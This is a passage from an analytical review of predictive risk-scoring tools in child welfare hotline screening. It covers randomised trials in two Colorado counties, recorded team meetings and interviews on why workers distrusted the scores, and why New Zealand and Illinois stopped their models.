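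The results for children are weaker still, because they compare referrals for which the team consulted the score with those for which it did not. Teams could choose whether to look, and may have done so when a case worried them. Removals within 75 days were more common when they had looked, at 0.36 percent (about 16 children) compared with 0.13 percent (about 10 children). Use of the tool is associated with fewer new referrals over two years in one table and with more in another. Neither result is good evidence about safety, and the paper does not report effects by race.

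Haim and Vaithianathan also compared referrals that had almost the same estimated risk but were shown in different colours on the screen. Teams were more likely to investigate, and to choose the more formal type of investigation, when the display was red rather than orange. Two of the other three colour changes made no difference. At the third, from very low to low risk, investigations unexpectedly became less common, so the effect of the red display may be partly due to chance.

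## Randomised trials in Colorado

Two Colorado counties have randomised when workers could see a child's risk score. In one, children had fewer hospital visits for injuries when workers could see the score, though the estimate is imprecise. In the other, seeing the score changed workers' decisions very little.

### What a lottery can settle

Random assignment avoids the main weakness of the before-and-after studies in Allegheny, where other changes coincided with the tool. If a computer randomly decides which families get a score, the families with and without one should be alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded. A new policy or a pandemic will then affect both groups. Any later difference between them comes from the score or from chance, and statisticians can estimate how large a difference chance alone might produce.

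The trials measure only the effect of showing workers a score for a particular family. Workers deciding about a family without a score have still been trained on the tool and see scores for other families, so they may not decide as they would in a county that never had it. The results also depend on what the county asks workers to do with the score. In both Colorado counties, the score was advisory and did not set a default decision.

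### A trial that used hospital records

*Better Together* reports a trial that Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills designed for one of Colorado's largest counties. They do not name the county, but it cannot be Douglas County, because they list Douglas among the places that already had a similar tool.

The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children in 2,832 referrals. About 170 workers took part. Each weekday morning, three or four teams of about six met to decide which families to investigate. After someone read out the caller's report, a team member looked the family up in the tool. For some families, the screen showed a score from 1 to 20 for each child, with the highest displayed most prominently, and for others it showed no score. The team then discussed the referral until everyone agreed. When a score was available, teams wrote it in their notes at least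 73 percent of the time.

When a household was first reported, the software randomly assigned the mother to have scores shown or withheld. Her children were supposed to keep that assignment if someone reported them again.

The random assignment did not go entirely to plan. The partner running the software overwrote some early assignments, so Grimon and Mills dropped 238 children. After an attempted repair in March 2021, siblings with different assignments all got scores if they appeared on one referral, which moved 80 children out of the control group. The software also assigned siblings separately where the records listed no mother, so three such siblings on one referral had a one in eight chance of staying in the control group, instead of one in two. Grimon and Mills adjust for this in their estimates.

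### Fewer injuries, within a wide margin

Grimon and Mills counted hospital visits across the state from 30 days after the referral until June 2022. They combined six kinds of visit into a "harm index": high-priority admissions, injuries, avoidable emergency visits, substance abuse or exposure, intentional injuries such as assault and self-harm, and diagnosed maltreatment. The 95 percent intervals below are calculated from their published 90 percent intervals and standard errors.

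| Outcome | Without the score | Effect of the score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury visits per 100 children | About 16 | −3.4 | −7.1 to +0.3 |
| Harm index, in standard deviations | 0 | −0.05 | −0.099 to −0.001 |
| Any hospital visit | 41% | −0.5 points | −3.9 to +2.8 |
| Referred again | 61% | −1.8 points | −5.7 to +2.1 |
| Removed from home | 3.5% | +0.3 points | −1.2 to +1.7 |

Injury visits fell by 21 percent, but the interval runs from a fall of about 44 percent to a rise of about 2 percent. The evidence for a fall in the harm index is slightly stronger, with an interval that only just excludes zero. Grimon and Mills had registered the outcomes in advance, but not how they would combine them into the index. They tried several other ways of combining them, and all the estimates had the same sign, with p-values from 0.045 to 0.10. When they assumed that the children whose status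 had changed had no relevant hospital visits, the fall in the index shrank to 0.041, with a p-value of 0.10.

The largest effect was a fall of about 60 percent in the share of children in the top one percent of the harm index. Only about 47 children across both groups were in that top one percent, and Grimon and Mills had not registered this outcome in advance.

The estimates have also changed between versions. The January 2025 abstract reports a 29 percent fall in injuries, which matches an analysis of 3,431 children. The latest version uses all 4,681 children and estimates a fall of 21 percent. Its estimates are again larger when it includes only children referred in the trial's first year, who had more time to appear in hospital records. Grimon and Mills had not registered that restriction either, so they now report the full sample. The full-sample estimate is more cautious and therefore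 preferable.

### Racial gaps and 170 Black children

Only 170 of the children, or 3.6 percent, were recorded as Black. Without the score, teams were 20 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child than another child. The score reduced this gap by an estimated 13 points, but the 95 percent interval runs from a 34-point reduction to an 8-point increase.

Grimon and Mills put more weight on children whose referral scored below the median, where the change was larger and statistically significant. Their regression implies roughly these investigation rates:

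| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Black children, lower scores | 69% | 32% |
| Other children, lower scores | 27% | 30% |
| Black children, higher scores | 43% | 41% |
| Other children, higher scores | 31% | 30% |

Grimon and Mills suggest that a low score may have prompted workers to judge Black children by the same standard as other low-scoring children. The 69 percent is odd, however, because it means that without the tool, teams investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than high-scoring ones. Some groups of Black children in this table have as few as 23 children, and siblings share a decision, so a few families could have produced the high rate. If so, the apparent improvement was partly a return to a normal rate.

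The result also depends on how the researchers measured race and risk. Race was missing for 29 percent of the children, and the main analysis counts them as not Black. When Grimon and Mills add race data from hospitals, the reduction among low-scoring children is smaller and no longer significant. It is also smaller and not significant in the analysis they registered in advance, which used the full range of scores instead of splitting it at the median.

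The harm index shows a similar pattern. The point estimates suggest that the tool reduced racial, ethnic, sex and income differences in harm by 55 to 82 percent, but none of these reductions is statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which Grimon and Mills later traced to an error in how a statistical command handled their variables.

### Workers did not follow the scores

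Teams investigated about 30 percent of children with or without the tool, and the rate hardly varied with the score in either group. If the score helped children, it was not because workers investigated more of those with high scores.

This finding has also changed over time. Halfway through the trial, Grimon and Mills's *The Effect of an Algorithmic Tool on Child Welfare Decision Making* described workers as already sensitive to underlying risk. A later draft reported that access to the tool made workers slightly less likely to investigate high-scoring children relative to low-scoring ones. That result came from including 544 children whose referrals had gone to an overflow group that did not use the tool, and it disappeared when the researchers excluded them.

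Workers could have produced a flat rate without choosing at random. State law requires an investigation for some allegations and rules it out for others, whatever the family's history. Many high-scoring children already had an open case, and 30 percent of those with the highest score had been through an investigation in the previous year, so another visit might have added little.

Grimon and Mills argue that workers chose better among children with similar scores. Because of the lottery, the two groups of children should have faced the same dangers at the start. When teams had the score, the children they did not investigate later suffered less harm than those not investigated without it, by 0.06 standard deviations (p of about 0.07). This suggests that teams with the score had sent investigators to more of the children in danger. Investigators also recorded injuries to about 11 percent of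 the children they visited, compared with 6 percent without the tool. The score is unlikely to have made investigators look harder for injuries, because they did not normally see it.

The injuries are good evidence that the mix of investigated children changed, but it is less clear that this change can explain the whole fall in harm. A fall of 0.05 standard deviations across all children equals about 0.17 per investigated child. If the score changed who was investigated in a third of those cases, each change would have had to prevent 0.5 standard deviations of harm on average. That is slightly more than the difference between children who entered foster care and those who did not (0.46), and a large effect to expect from redirecting one investigation.

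A further test by Grimon and Mills is weaker evidence than it appears that better targeting reduced harm. They drew a thousand random groups of children and found that the groups with the largest improvement in targeting also had the largest fall in harm. But they measured targeting by the harm to children whom teams did not investigate, who make up about 70 percent of every group. If harm to those children happened to fall by 1, harm in the whole group would fall by about 0.7 by arithmetic alone, which is close to the reported slope of 0.72.

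### Did the score free workers' attention?

The tool summarised a family's history but did not take the new allegation into account. Grimon and Mills think this helped because a team that did not have to piece together years of old reports could spend more effort on what the caller had just said and how it fitted with that history.

The researchers looked for signs of this in the teams' notes. When teams had the score, their notes were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody (from 59 percent, p = 0.059) and 4.3 points more likely to contain words about time, such as "new", "prior" or "immediate" (from 65 percent, p = 0.039). Discussions were not significantly longer or shorter. The fall in harm was almost entirely among complicated referrals, which the researchers identified by expressions of uncertainty in the notes, a discussion of at least 15 minutes or a recent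 hospital visit.

The benefit for complicated referrals fits the explanation well, since a summary should save the most effort in those cases. The word counts are weaker evidence. The list of time words includes "history", "past" and "previous" as well as "new" and "current", so the increase could mean that workers talked more about the family's past but not more about the allegation. The mentions of siblings may simply reflect a screen that listed every child.

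Seeing any number, whatever it was, may also have reminded teams to think about history. Grimon and Mills cannot rule this out. In about 11 percent of cases assigned to have a score, workers looked for one and could not find it, and those children did no better than the control group. That suggests the number mattered, but the estimate is too imprecise to exclude a benefit of the usual size.

### The Douglas County trial

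Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman evaluated the Douglas County Decision Aide in *Algorithms and Decision-Making* (2025). All three also worked on *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026), which analyses recorded meetings from the same trial. The study, covered in the next section, describes the trial's effects as unexpectedly modest.

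Workers with access to scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk referrals, and no less likely to close low-risk ones. Eiermann and colleagues suggest this may reflect caution. A high score may make a team more worried about closing a referral that later turns out badly, even if the team would otherwise have seen no reason to visit.

The developers built both tools in much the same way, but the trials differed in several respects.

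| | Unnamed county | Douglas County |
|---|---|---|
| Data behind the tool | Records from across Colorado | Records from the Denver area, without Douglas County |
| Chance of removal at a score of 20 | 48% | 35% |
| What the lottery assigned | Households | Teams |
| Families reported again | Meant to keep their status | Assigned afresh |
| When teams saw the score | Before discussing the decision | After an initial discussion and assessment |
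| Main outcomes | Decisions and hospital visits | Decisions |

Apart from the hospital records, the two trials had similar results. In the unnamed county, the score had no clear effect on how many children the teams investigated, how many came back to the agency's attention or how many were removed from home. Without the hospital records, that trial would also have found little change. Grimon and Mills present those records as an addition to the Douglas County trial, so the Douglas results are not evidence that injuries stayed the same there.

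The timing of the score may also matter. If the score works by directing attention, teams need to see it before their discussion. Douglas County's teams opened the tool after they had reviewed the family's history, read the report and formed a view. By then the score could mostly confirm or challenge their decision. Nobody has tested this explanation by varying when teams see the score.

Douglas County's design also makes longer-term effects harder to detect. A family's first referral could go to a team without the tool and its next to a team with it, so the two groups would become more alike over several referrals. Chance alone could also explain much of the contrast, since the interval for injuries in the unnamed county is consistent with no effect.

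### Spillover between families and teams

Trials like these can understate an effect if the control group also benefits from the tool. In the unnamed county, the same teams discussed families with and without scores. A worker who had seen hundreds of scores might learn what kind of history produces a score of 19 and apply that knowledge to a family whose score was hidden. The same could happen in Douglas County if workers moved between teams with and without the tool.

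Grimon and Mills checked whether decisions about control families changed on days when a larger share of the other families had scores. They found no difference in investigations, time spent or later harm. This is evidence against spillover within a day, but the test would not detect habits that workers picked up gradually over 17 months.

### What the trials mean for default decisions

Grimon and Mills doubt that a default to investigate high-scoring families, like Allegheny's, would have helped in their county. Among children who scored 20 but whom teams decided not to investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the control group's average when teams lacked the tool and about 0.1 above it when they had the tool. Teams with the tool had apparently already found most of the children whom a default would have caught. The estimate comes from a small group, and the difference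 has a p-value of 0.07.

They also simulated investigating only the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. This rule would have sent investigators to significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers chose on their own. This resembles the result from Allegheny, where following the score alone would have produced a wider racial gap than workers' decisions did.

A trial outside Colorado suggests that a score can change decisions about high-risk children even without a default. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, by Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, randomised access to a score for 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. With the score, more of the children at highest predicted risk entered foster care or received services, and later referrals fell. The researchers found no evidence that racial disparities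 widened. The fall in referrals is encouraging but ambiguous, because there is less opportunity to report parents while their child is in foster care.

The benefit could be weaker in Allegheny than in the unnamed Colorado county. In Allegheny, no team discusses the referral, and the screener sees a single score or label for the household, which doesn't prompt them to think about each child. The AFST also uses the current allegation, which the Colorado tool left for workers to assess. Grimon and Mills suspect that keeping some information out of the model reminded workers that their own judgement was needed.

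The default is the largest difference between Allegheny and the Colorado trials. Rittenhouse and colleagues inferred that it helped to narrow Allegheny's racial gap. The Colorado trials cannot show whether it did, because a default can change a decision even when workers learn nothing from the score. To measure its effect, a county would have to randomly assign high-scoring families to either the default or workers' judgement alone.

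## Why frontline workers found the scores unhelpful or wrong

The Colorado trials found that seeing a score changed few decisions. Recordings from one of those trials and interviews in Allegheny County give some of the reasons. Many of the workers' complaints about the models are accurate. In others, the workers misunderstood what the models contain, but neither county had taught them much about that.

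### What Douglas County's teams did with the score

Douglas County filmed 52 of the meetings in which teams of caseworkers decide whether to investigate a referral. Eiermann and colleagues had usable recordings of 41 meetings, which covered 207 referrals and took place soon after the county began using the tool in 2019. Only some of the teams could see the score, and they opened the tool only after forming a view. Teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each referral, with a range of one to 40 minutes.

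In the recordings, team members never criticised a score that matched their view. They said it "makes sense" or "sounds about right" and moved on.

Scores in the middle of the 20-point scale annoyed workers. One team, undecided about a complicated referral, looked up the score, found an 8 and was still undecided. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another called middle scores "useless". The complaint is partly fair, because a team must choose between two actions and the predicted chance of removal changes only moderately across the middle of the scale. Still, an 8 was informative, because children who scored below 9 had less than a 5 percent chance of removal within two years. The screen showed these percentages beside the score, but the teams discussed only the score.

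The scores were also easy to misread because the developers set the ranks using families from the whole Denver area, according to their report, *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues, 2019). Douglas County is richer and its families tend to score lower, so a 12 was higher by local standards than it seemed.

When the score differed from the team's judgment, workers looked for faults in the score. One worker guessed a score of 8 and learned that it was 15. After hearing that the family's history was "not too bad", the worker stuck with 8. Another team closed a possible neglect referral with a score of 19. One member argued that the child had food, had soap "even if it's small pieces", and had eventually made it home from school.

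That team may have been right, but Eiermann and colleagues did not follow the children to find out. The developers' analysis of older referrals gives a rough idea of how often such a decision would be wrong. Before the tool existed, Douglas County's staff had closed the referrals of over 40 percent of the children who would have scored 20. Within two years, 27 percent of those children had come back to the agency's attention and been removed from their homes. Judged by removal, a team that dismissed a 20 would be right about three times in four, but its mistakes could leave children in danger.

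### Two changed decisions and a flat line

Eiermann and colleagues found only two referrals in which a high score changed the outcome. In the first, a team had decided to close a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. After the team saw a score of 16, one member said the child's cuts left them "on the fence" and urged the others to reconsider. The second report alleged sexual abuse, and the team had planned to close it because the child already had another open referral. After seeing a score of 20, one worker was uncomfortable closing the report. The team messaged the colleagues handling the open referral and proposed a single investigation.

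Both changes led to more intervention. Eiermann and colleagues describe no case in which a low score talked a team out of an investigation.

They also ran a logistic regression to see whether teams investigated more often as scores rose. The coefficient was −0.02, with a standard error of 0.04 (p = 0.72). Each extra point was associated with about 2 percent lower odds of an investigation, which is statistically indistinguishable from no association. But the sample was small, and the 95 percent interval for a ten-point increase in score runs from roughly a 60 percent fall in the odds to an 80 percent rise.

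This result is better evidence of how teams judged families in the first place than of how often scores made them reconsider, though Eiermann and colleagues treat it as confirmation that scores seldom did. A team that weighed a family's history as the model does would investigate high-scoring families more often even without seeing the scores. These teams apparently gave more weight to other things, above all the new report.

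The workers knew that researchers would study the recordings, so they may have been more careful to open the tool as instructed. Eiermann and colleagues doubt that the workers censored themselves much, since they also chatted freely about personal interests.

### Interviews and surveys in Allegheny County

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, describe what nine call screeners and four supervisors thought of the AFST. The researchers sat with screeners during 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation made with the tool, and watched supervisors make 14 decisions. The July 2021 interviews in Cheng and colleagues' study of racial disparities appear to be with the same 13 people, so the two papers are one body of evidence.

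Most of the workers said the score played a minor part in their decisions, and one said, "I hate it". Yet all four supervisors and four of the screeners also said it helped when they were unsure or, in one case, in a hurry. Like the Douglas County teams, the workers had trouble with the middle of the scale and generally disregarded scores of about 10 to 14.

Screeners had expressed similarly mixed feelings in an earlier survey, part of a study of the tool's introduction that the Allegheny County Department of Human Services hired the consultancy Hornby Zeller Associates to carry out. The department's *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) reports that in February 2017, half of the screeners were confident that the tool could assess risk. Nearly three quarters said they occasionally met a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11 percent said they frequently did. Some of these scores probably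 were wrong, because the software fault described earlier was affecting the tool at the time.

The share of respondents who thought the tool would make their practice worse rose from 6 to 11 percent between two surveys. Judging by the percentages, only about 18 people answered, so small shifts mean little, and this one was probably an increase from one person to two.

### Which complaints fit the models

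Kawakami and colleagues compared the workers' beliefs with the published weights of the AFST's second version. The county had adjusted the weights slightly by 2021, so the comparison may be inaccurate in places. The table below also includes the Douglas County tool.

| Complaint | Douglas County tool | AFST, second version |
|---|---|---|
| The score leaves out the new allegation | True | Partly true: the model includes its broad type |
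| The score predicts removal, not present danger | True | True |
| Repeated reports push the score up | Probably true: earlier referrals are among the inputs | True |
| Large families get higher scores | Probably true: the highest-scoring child counts | Partly true |
| A parent's criminal record pushes the score up | False | True of stays in the county jail |

### The new allegation

In Douglas County this complaint was accurate, and trainers had told the workers so. One team decided to investigate because a child had been hurt in a fight with the mother. A worker remarked that without the family's earlier criminal records the score "would be a 1", because the tool had no information about the injury. The worker was right that the tool lacked this information, but it did not use the criminal records either.

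The developers left the allegation out of the model so that the score would add a summary of the family's history to what the team had just read. But workers often judged the score as a rating of the whole referral. One team thought a score was too high "probably because of the alcohol", since the report mentioned a parent's drinking but also said the parents had been sober for two weeks. The mention of drinking in the new report could not have raised the score, though earlier reports of drinking might have.

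The AFST has included the allegation since its second version, but only as a broad category such as "Caregiver Substance Abuse". In 2021 some workers still believed that the allegation made no difference to the score. One worker told a researcher this, but when the worker reran an old truancy referral with new allegations of substance abuse and neglect, the score rose.

The narrower complaint, that a risk category leaves out the details of a case, was sound. Cheng and colleagues watched a screener handle a report that a mother was withholding her daughter's prescribed psychiatric medicine. The tool put the referral under the low-risk default, and the screener wanted to override it because the allegation was serious and had been reported before.

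### Removal in two years or danger now

Allegheny's screeners asked callers whether there was food in the fridge and sheets on the beds, and whether the parents had problems with drugs, alcohol or violence. They wanted to know if the child was safe now, but the model estimates the chance that the child will be removed from home within two years.

The workers understood this difference. The developers had deliberately chosen the longer period to balance the workers' attention to the present. In 2018 a deputy director of the county's human services department described the problem as getting screeners to trust the score. Kawakami and colleagues found that lack of trust was only part of the problem. Some workers rejected basing a screening decision on a long-term forecast, however accurate. Others were willing to consider long-term risk but did not know how to combine it with an immediate decision.

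In one case, a judge asked the county to look into the family of a child who was already in custody after a juvenile court hearing. The family had several earlier referrals and had used public behavioural health services more than 50 times, and the score was 20. The screener wanted to close the referral because visiting the home would not help a child who was not there. The score may have been an accurate forecast, but it was no use in deciding whether a visit would help, at least if no other children lived there.

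Four screeners and one supervisor also objected to using removal as a stand-in for maltreatment. One claimed that most children enter care because of conflict with their parents, without any abuse. Cheng and colleagues did not check this claim. Another observed that the agency's involvement raises the chance of removal, "because we're the only ones that can remove the children". Five screeners and two supervisors raised similar doubts about predicting re-referral, but the county had already dropped that model in 2018.

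The workers' own approach can also miss neglected children, since a child may be the subject of ten calls, none alarming enough to prompt a visit. A long-term score should help most with such families. One screener had heard the tool described as a way to find children who slip through the cracks, but was unconvinced because the families it kept flagging were "tripping on every single crack" and the agency already knew them well.

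### Long histories and large families

Six screeners and three supervisors told Cheng and colleagues that the AFST scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public agencies and too low if they had little. One pointed out that families with private insurance see private therapists, who leave no county record. The workers described the data fairly but were less accurate about welfare benefits. The county had removed at least some of the public benefits data in 2018, and even in the first version of the tool, receiving benefits was associated with a lower score for 45 percent of families, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. But one supervisor noted that poorer families could still score higher because of other records that tend to go with poverty.

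The workers were right that repeated reports raise the score. Several complained of "retaliation reports", in which separated parents keep reporting each other. The researchers saw such a referral from a divorced couple who had made three unsubstantiated reports. A screener who speaks to the caller may detect a grudge, but the model only counts the referrals. However, a parent with a grudge can be telling the truth, and a screener who has heard many false reports may dismiss a real one too quickly.

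Workers also believed that every person added to a referral raised the score. Kawakami and colleagues call this only partly correct. In the published weights, more parents, alleged perpetrators and victims raise the score, but more children lower it. The workers may have been more accurate than this suggests, because the screen shows only the highest-scoring child's score.

Adding an adult to a referral can change the score because the model also uses that adult's records. One screener described a mother with no agency history whose referral became an automatic screen-in once the father was included, because he had children in other families that the agency knew well. In another case, staff overrode a high score that seemed to come from a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. A Douglas County team made the same complaint about a parent the child never stayed with overnight.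 Both models use a person's role in the referral, such as parent or alleged perpetrator, but not how much time that person spends with the child.

### Reports that workers thought were biased

Five Allegheny screeners thought the scores were too high for Black families because people report Black families too readily. One said many of these reports were "bogus". Another described a white 15-year-old who needed nine root canals. His dentist had tried for five years to get him to come in but never reported the family, and the screener thought this was because the boy was white.

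Because the AFST counts reports, biased reporting would affect the score in the way these workers feared. A screener's impressions cannot establish how much bias there is. Through 2017, 47 percent of Black children and 39 percent of white children scored in the high range (15 to 20), and part of that gap could reflect real differences in danger.

Some of the five said they took biased reporting into account when they made decisions. If workers did this in the tool's first years, it is hard to see in the data, because Fogliato and colleagues found that staff were more likely to investigate a referral about a Black child than one about a white child with the same score.

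### Old records and a mistake about crime

Kawakami and colleagues watched a screener set aside a parent's criminal history because the parent had stayed out of trouble for ten years and had "started a new life". The AFST cannot make the same allowance with a variable that records whether someone has ever been in the county jail. Screeners had raised a related complaint in the 2017 survey, that the tool could not detect when a family was getting help and improving.

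Douglas County's teams complained about old criminal records too, but their tool did not use parents' criminal history. It used child protection and public benefits data, including past juvenile justice cases and active court cases (probably child protection proceedings). The confusion is understandable because, before opening the tool, each team read the family's child protection history together with the parents' court records and called all of it "priors". When the score appeared, few team members seemed to remember that the tool had only part of this information.

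The mistake could lead a team to give a score too little weight or too much. A team that attributes a 19 to an old arrest has a reason to ignore the score, even though it came from child protection or benefits records. If the score is low, the team may think it already accounts for a father's violent convictions. In one recorded meeting, a worker suggested that the score was low because the family's only history was a single drink-driving charge, which the tool had never included.

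### What workers were told

Douglas County gave its staff three hours of training. According to Vaithianathan and colleagues, trainers briefly explained how the model worked and spent much of the time on policy and mock meetings. They stressed that a high score did not require an investigation. Some workers admitted in the recorded meetings that they had not read the training materials, and one compared them to the papers people skim at graduate school.

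Before the launch, staff had also practised on recent referrals. They made a decision, saw the score, discussed whether to change their minds and then found out what had happened to the family. Vaithianathan and colleagues report a strong consensus that the scores made teams think more critically. The later recordings show little sign of this. One difference is that workers in the practice sessions could see when a score had picked up something they had missed, while in real meetings they got no such feedback.

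The county then spent four weeks showing the score first before the team's discussion and then after it, and chose to show it after. Some had worried that a team that saw a high score at the start would investigate without thinking further. The recordings suggest the opposite problem, because teams had already made a decision by the time they saw the score and were inclined to defend it.

In Allegheny's 2017 survey, every screener who answered felt adequately prepared, and 94 percent said they understood what the score was predicting. In 2021, Kawakami and colleagues found that most workers knew very little about how the tool worked, and one asked the interviewer to explain it. These findings can both be true, because someone can know that a score predicts removal without knowing what goes into it. The model had also changed since the survey, and several of the screeners had started the job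 after the tool was introduced.

The county published the tool's variables and weights online, but deliberately told its workers little about them in case they changed the inputs to get the score they wanted. Workers still experimented, running the tool with and without a relative to see what difference it made, and bet informally on what the score would be. A supervisor who reran one referral saw the score drop from 14 to 7 for no apparent reason. Experiences like this convinced some workers that the tool was unreliable, and one compared using it to "religious faith".

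Several workers wanted the screen to show the main reasons for each score. That would have helped in Denmark, where a social worker could not see that a two-year-old reported for neglect had scored 1 because of age. It might also have corrected the mistake about criminal records in Douglas County. But neither county's study tested this change, and Cheng and colleagues warn that such explanations have made people's decisions worse in some other experiments.

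### How deep the distrust went

"Distrust" fairly describes what some Allegheny workers felt, but it is too strong a word for Douglas County. Eiermann and colleagues found that teams there disbelieved particular scores but did not resist the tool on principle. The teams opened it when they were supposed to, took very high and very low scores seriously, and did not treat it as a threat to their authority.

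Workers were also selective in their criticism. If the tool gave too much weight to history, some of the scores that matched a team's judgment must have been wrong for the same reason, but no one objected to those. Workers probably made some of these criticisms to defend decisions they had already made, even when they described the model correctly.

Several things may explain the stronger feelings in Allegheny. Its workers had used the AFST for about five years, including a long period of faulty scores, while the Douglas County tool was new. A high score in Allegheny also changed the default decision. And people may say harsher things in a confidential interview than in a meeting their employer is filming.

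Workers seem to object to only some kinds of scoring. For *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, Saxena and Guha (2023) spent two years at a Wisconsin agency that looks after children once a case is open. Caseworkers there disliked an algorithm that set the level of foster care and the payment to foster parents. It recommended placements that were not available, and it cut the payment when a child improved, so caseworkers adjusted the inputs to keep good placements going. They much preferred a second tool, which their own agency had designed for use in team meetings to score the effects of trauma. The agency had put a lot of resources into training and supervision for it. However, that tool does not predict what a family will do, so we can't infer much from its popularity about whether workers would welcome a better hotline score.

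### Pressure to agree

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' own list of questions includes whether caseworkers will be afraid to "defy the score". The department answers that supervisors have full discretion, and cites how often they override the "mandatory" label.

Workers can feel that overriding a score is risky even when overrides are common. Workers told Kawakami and colleagues about monthly meetings where an analytics team discussed how often staff had overridden the high-risk label. No one had told them what rate was acceptable, but some felt they had exceeded it in certain months. "Someone's watching", one supervisor said. Several workers admitted that they sometimes followed a score against their own judgement.

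One screener said the score had never changed their recommendation. But during the researchers' visit, the same screener was about to recommend closing a referral, saw a high score and recommended an investigation instead, explaining, "I have to recommend it". The score was below the level that triggers the default.

Supervisors found it tedious to justify overrides in writing and doubted that anyone used what they wrote. When workers did get a reply to their feedback, it tended to explain why the score was right, and some stopped giving feedback. Workers thought they disagreed with the tool less than they once had. Consistent with this, the county investigated far more of its high-risk referrals by 2020 than in the tool's first years, although new rules for families with open cases account for some of the rise. If workers agree with the score partly to avoid trouble, a higher rate of agreement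 does not show that they have come to trust it.

Supervisors also faced pressure not to open investigations. Investigators complained to them about being sent to families for no obvious reason, and supervisors could not easily explain why because investigators cannot see the score. One supervisor closed a referral that had scored 13 partly to spare investigators the work. A screener estimated that following the AFST every time would require at least 50 percent more caseworkers.

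Douglas County's recordings contain much less of this. One team worried that a supervisor might overturn its decision to close a referral "because of the score". The county had planned for managers to review high-scoring referrals that teams wanted to close.

### What families think

Researchers have studied the workers more than the families those workers investigate. Kawakami and colleagues mention workshops in which Brown and others asked affected communities about their concerns and what would make them more comfortable with such tools. They also cite a study of what parents and social workers across the United States consider fair, though the participants may have had no experience with risk scores.

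Some workers tried to see the score from the family's side. One screener had a niece with three children by three different fathers and called her "really a good mother", but was sure the score would be high if anyone ever reported the niece.

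## Why agencies withdrew, paused or kept their tools

Workers' complaints do not seem to have decided whether most agencies kept their models. Officials in the five places below stopped a model or a planned test of one, and mainly gave other reasons.

| Place | What officials stopped | How far it had got | Main reason they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | Study of a model that scored newborns (November 2014) | Planned | It would watch children at risk without helping them |
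| Los Angeles County | Project AURA (by May 2017) | Trial, finished in October 2014 | Too many false positives and a secret formula |
| Illinois | Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback (December 2017) | In use | Poor predictions |
| Hackney, London | Early Help Profiling System (by October 2019) | Trial that prompted no action | Limited data of uneven quality |
| Oregon | Safety at Screening Tool (June 2022) | In use since 2018 | Racial disparities and a new screening process |

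### The study New Zealand's minister stopped

Before she helped build the AFST, Vaithianathan led a University of Auckland team that developed a model for New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development. It scored children in families on welfare benefits, whether or not anyone had reported concerns about them. *Governing by Algorithm?* (Bukowitz and O'Loughlin, 2022), a teaching case based partly on interviews with officials, gives the model's AUC as 0.76 for predicting a substantiated finding of maltreatment by age five.

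That figure came from old records, and the ministry wanted to test the model on new births. It planned to score about 60,000 babies born in 2015, according to released documents described in McLean's *Call to stop child abuse risk modelling study*. Two years later, researchers would check how many of the high-scoring babies had come to the authorities' attention. Anne Tolley, the new Minister for Social Development, stopped the study in November 2014 and wrote on the briefing paper, "These are children, not lab rats". The public learned of this in July 2015.

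Tolley told the NZ Herald that she would not let officials stand back and watch children being abused in order to complete a study. But the ministry had not meant to withhold services. Tim Dare, an ethicist who had reviewed the model, said the study would not have changed the help the babies received.

Dare was right that nobody would have lost any help, but researchers would have had warnings about particular babies with no routine way to act on them. The scientific reason for this was that if social workers had acted on the scores, a high-scoring child who stayed safe could have been either wrongly flagged or successfully protected.

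The ministry had commissioned two scientific reviews to give the ethics committee differing views. Nevil Pierse, a public health statistician, thought the data were poor and called the project largely an "excuse for inaction" on the causes of abuse, such as poverty. Aron Shlonsky, a professor of social work, supported it as long as effective services followed the predictions. Because the ministry had sought differing views, the split is not strong evidence of what researchers in general thought.

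In its application, the ministry acknowledged that it would use people's data without their individual consent, and it asked the committee to consider the application in secret. Tolley doubted that families would accept a visit from social workers prompted by a prediction. The Associated Press reported that Emily Keddell, a professor of social work, had found that the model would probably have flagged more Māori families for investigation.

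Bukowitz and O'Loughlin conclude that consultation and management, not the model's predictive ability, seem to have decided the outcome. Tolley did allow a smaller test in which some intake workers would see scores for 20 old cases, others would not, and both groups' decisions would be compared with an expert panel's. But the larger study was meant to show how well the model predicted maltreatment among newborns, and 20 old cases could not show that.

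### Illinois and the "100 percent" scores

Illinois paid $366,000 for a version of Rapid Safety Feedback, the Eckerd tool that showed no sign of reducing repeat maltreatment in the later national study. The Illinois version gave each child reported to the hotline a score from 1 to 100, which the state presented as the probability that the child would die or suffer severe injury within two years.

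*DCFS says it's scrapping predictive analytics program* (Miller, 2017) quotes the *Chicago Tribune*'s finding that the program gave more than 4,100 children at least a 90 percent probability of being killed or severely injured. For 369 of them, all under 9, the probability was 100 percent. These probabilities are not believable, because they imply that about 3,700 of the 4,100 children would suffer such harm.

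Eckerd Connects, the Florida nonprofit behind the tool, replied that the scores measured how closely a child's case matched past cases of death and serious harm. Many children who survive unharmed have similar histories, so a close match does not mean a high probability of death or serious harm. Eckerd called the wording on the state's website confusing and said it had corrected it. It added that 4,100 was less than 3 percent of the more than 150,000 cases it had analysed over two years. That is about 40 a week across the state, but caseworkers felt overwhelmed by the alerts.

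The tool also missed children who died. Semaj Crosby, aged 17 months, had not received a high-risk score before she was found dead in April 2017, although the agency had investigated her family at least ten times. Gizmodo reported that the software had also not flagged Itachi Boyle, another child under two. The agency's director, Beverly Walker, said the tool "didn't seem to be predicting much" and ended the programme that December.

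A director could understandably lose confidence in the tool after it missed two deaths, but the reported figures are not enough to calculate its detection rate or precision.

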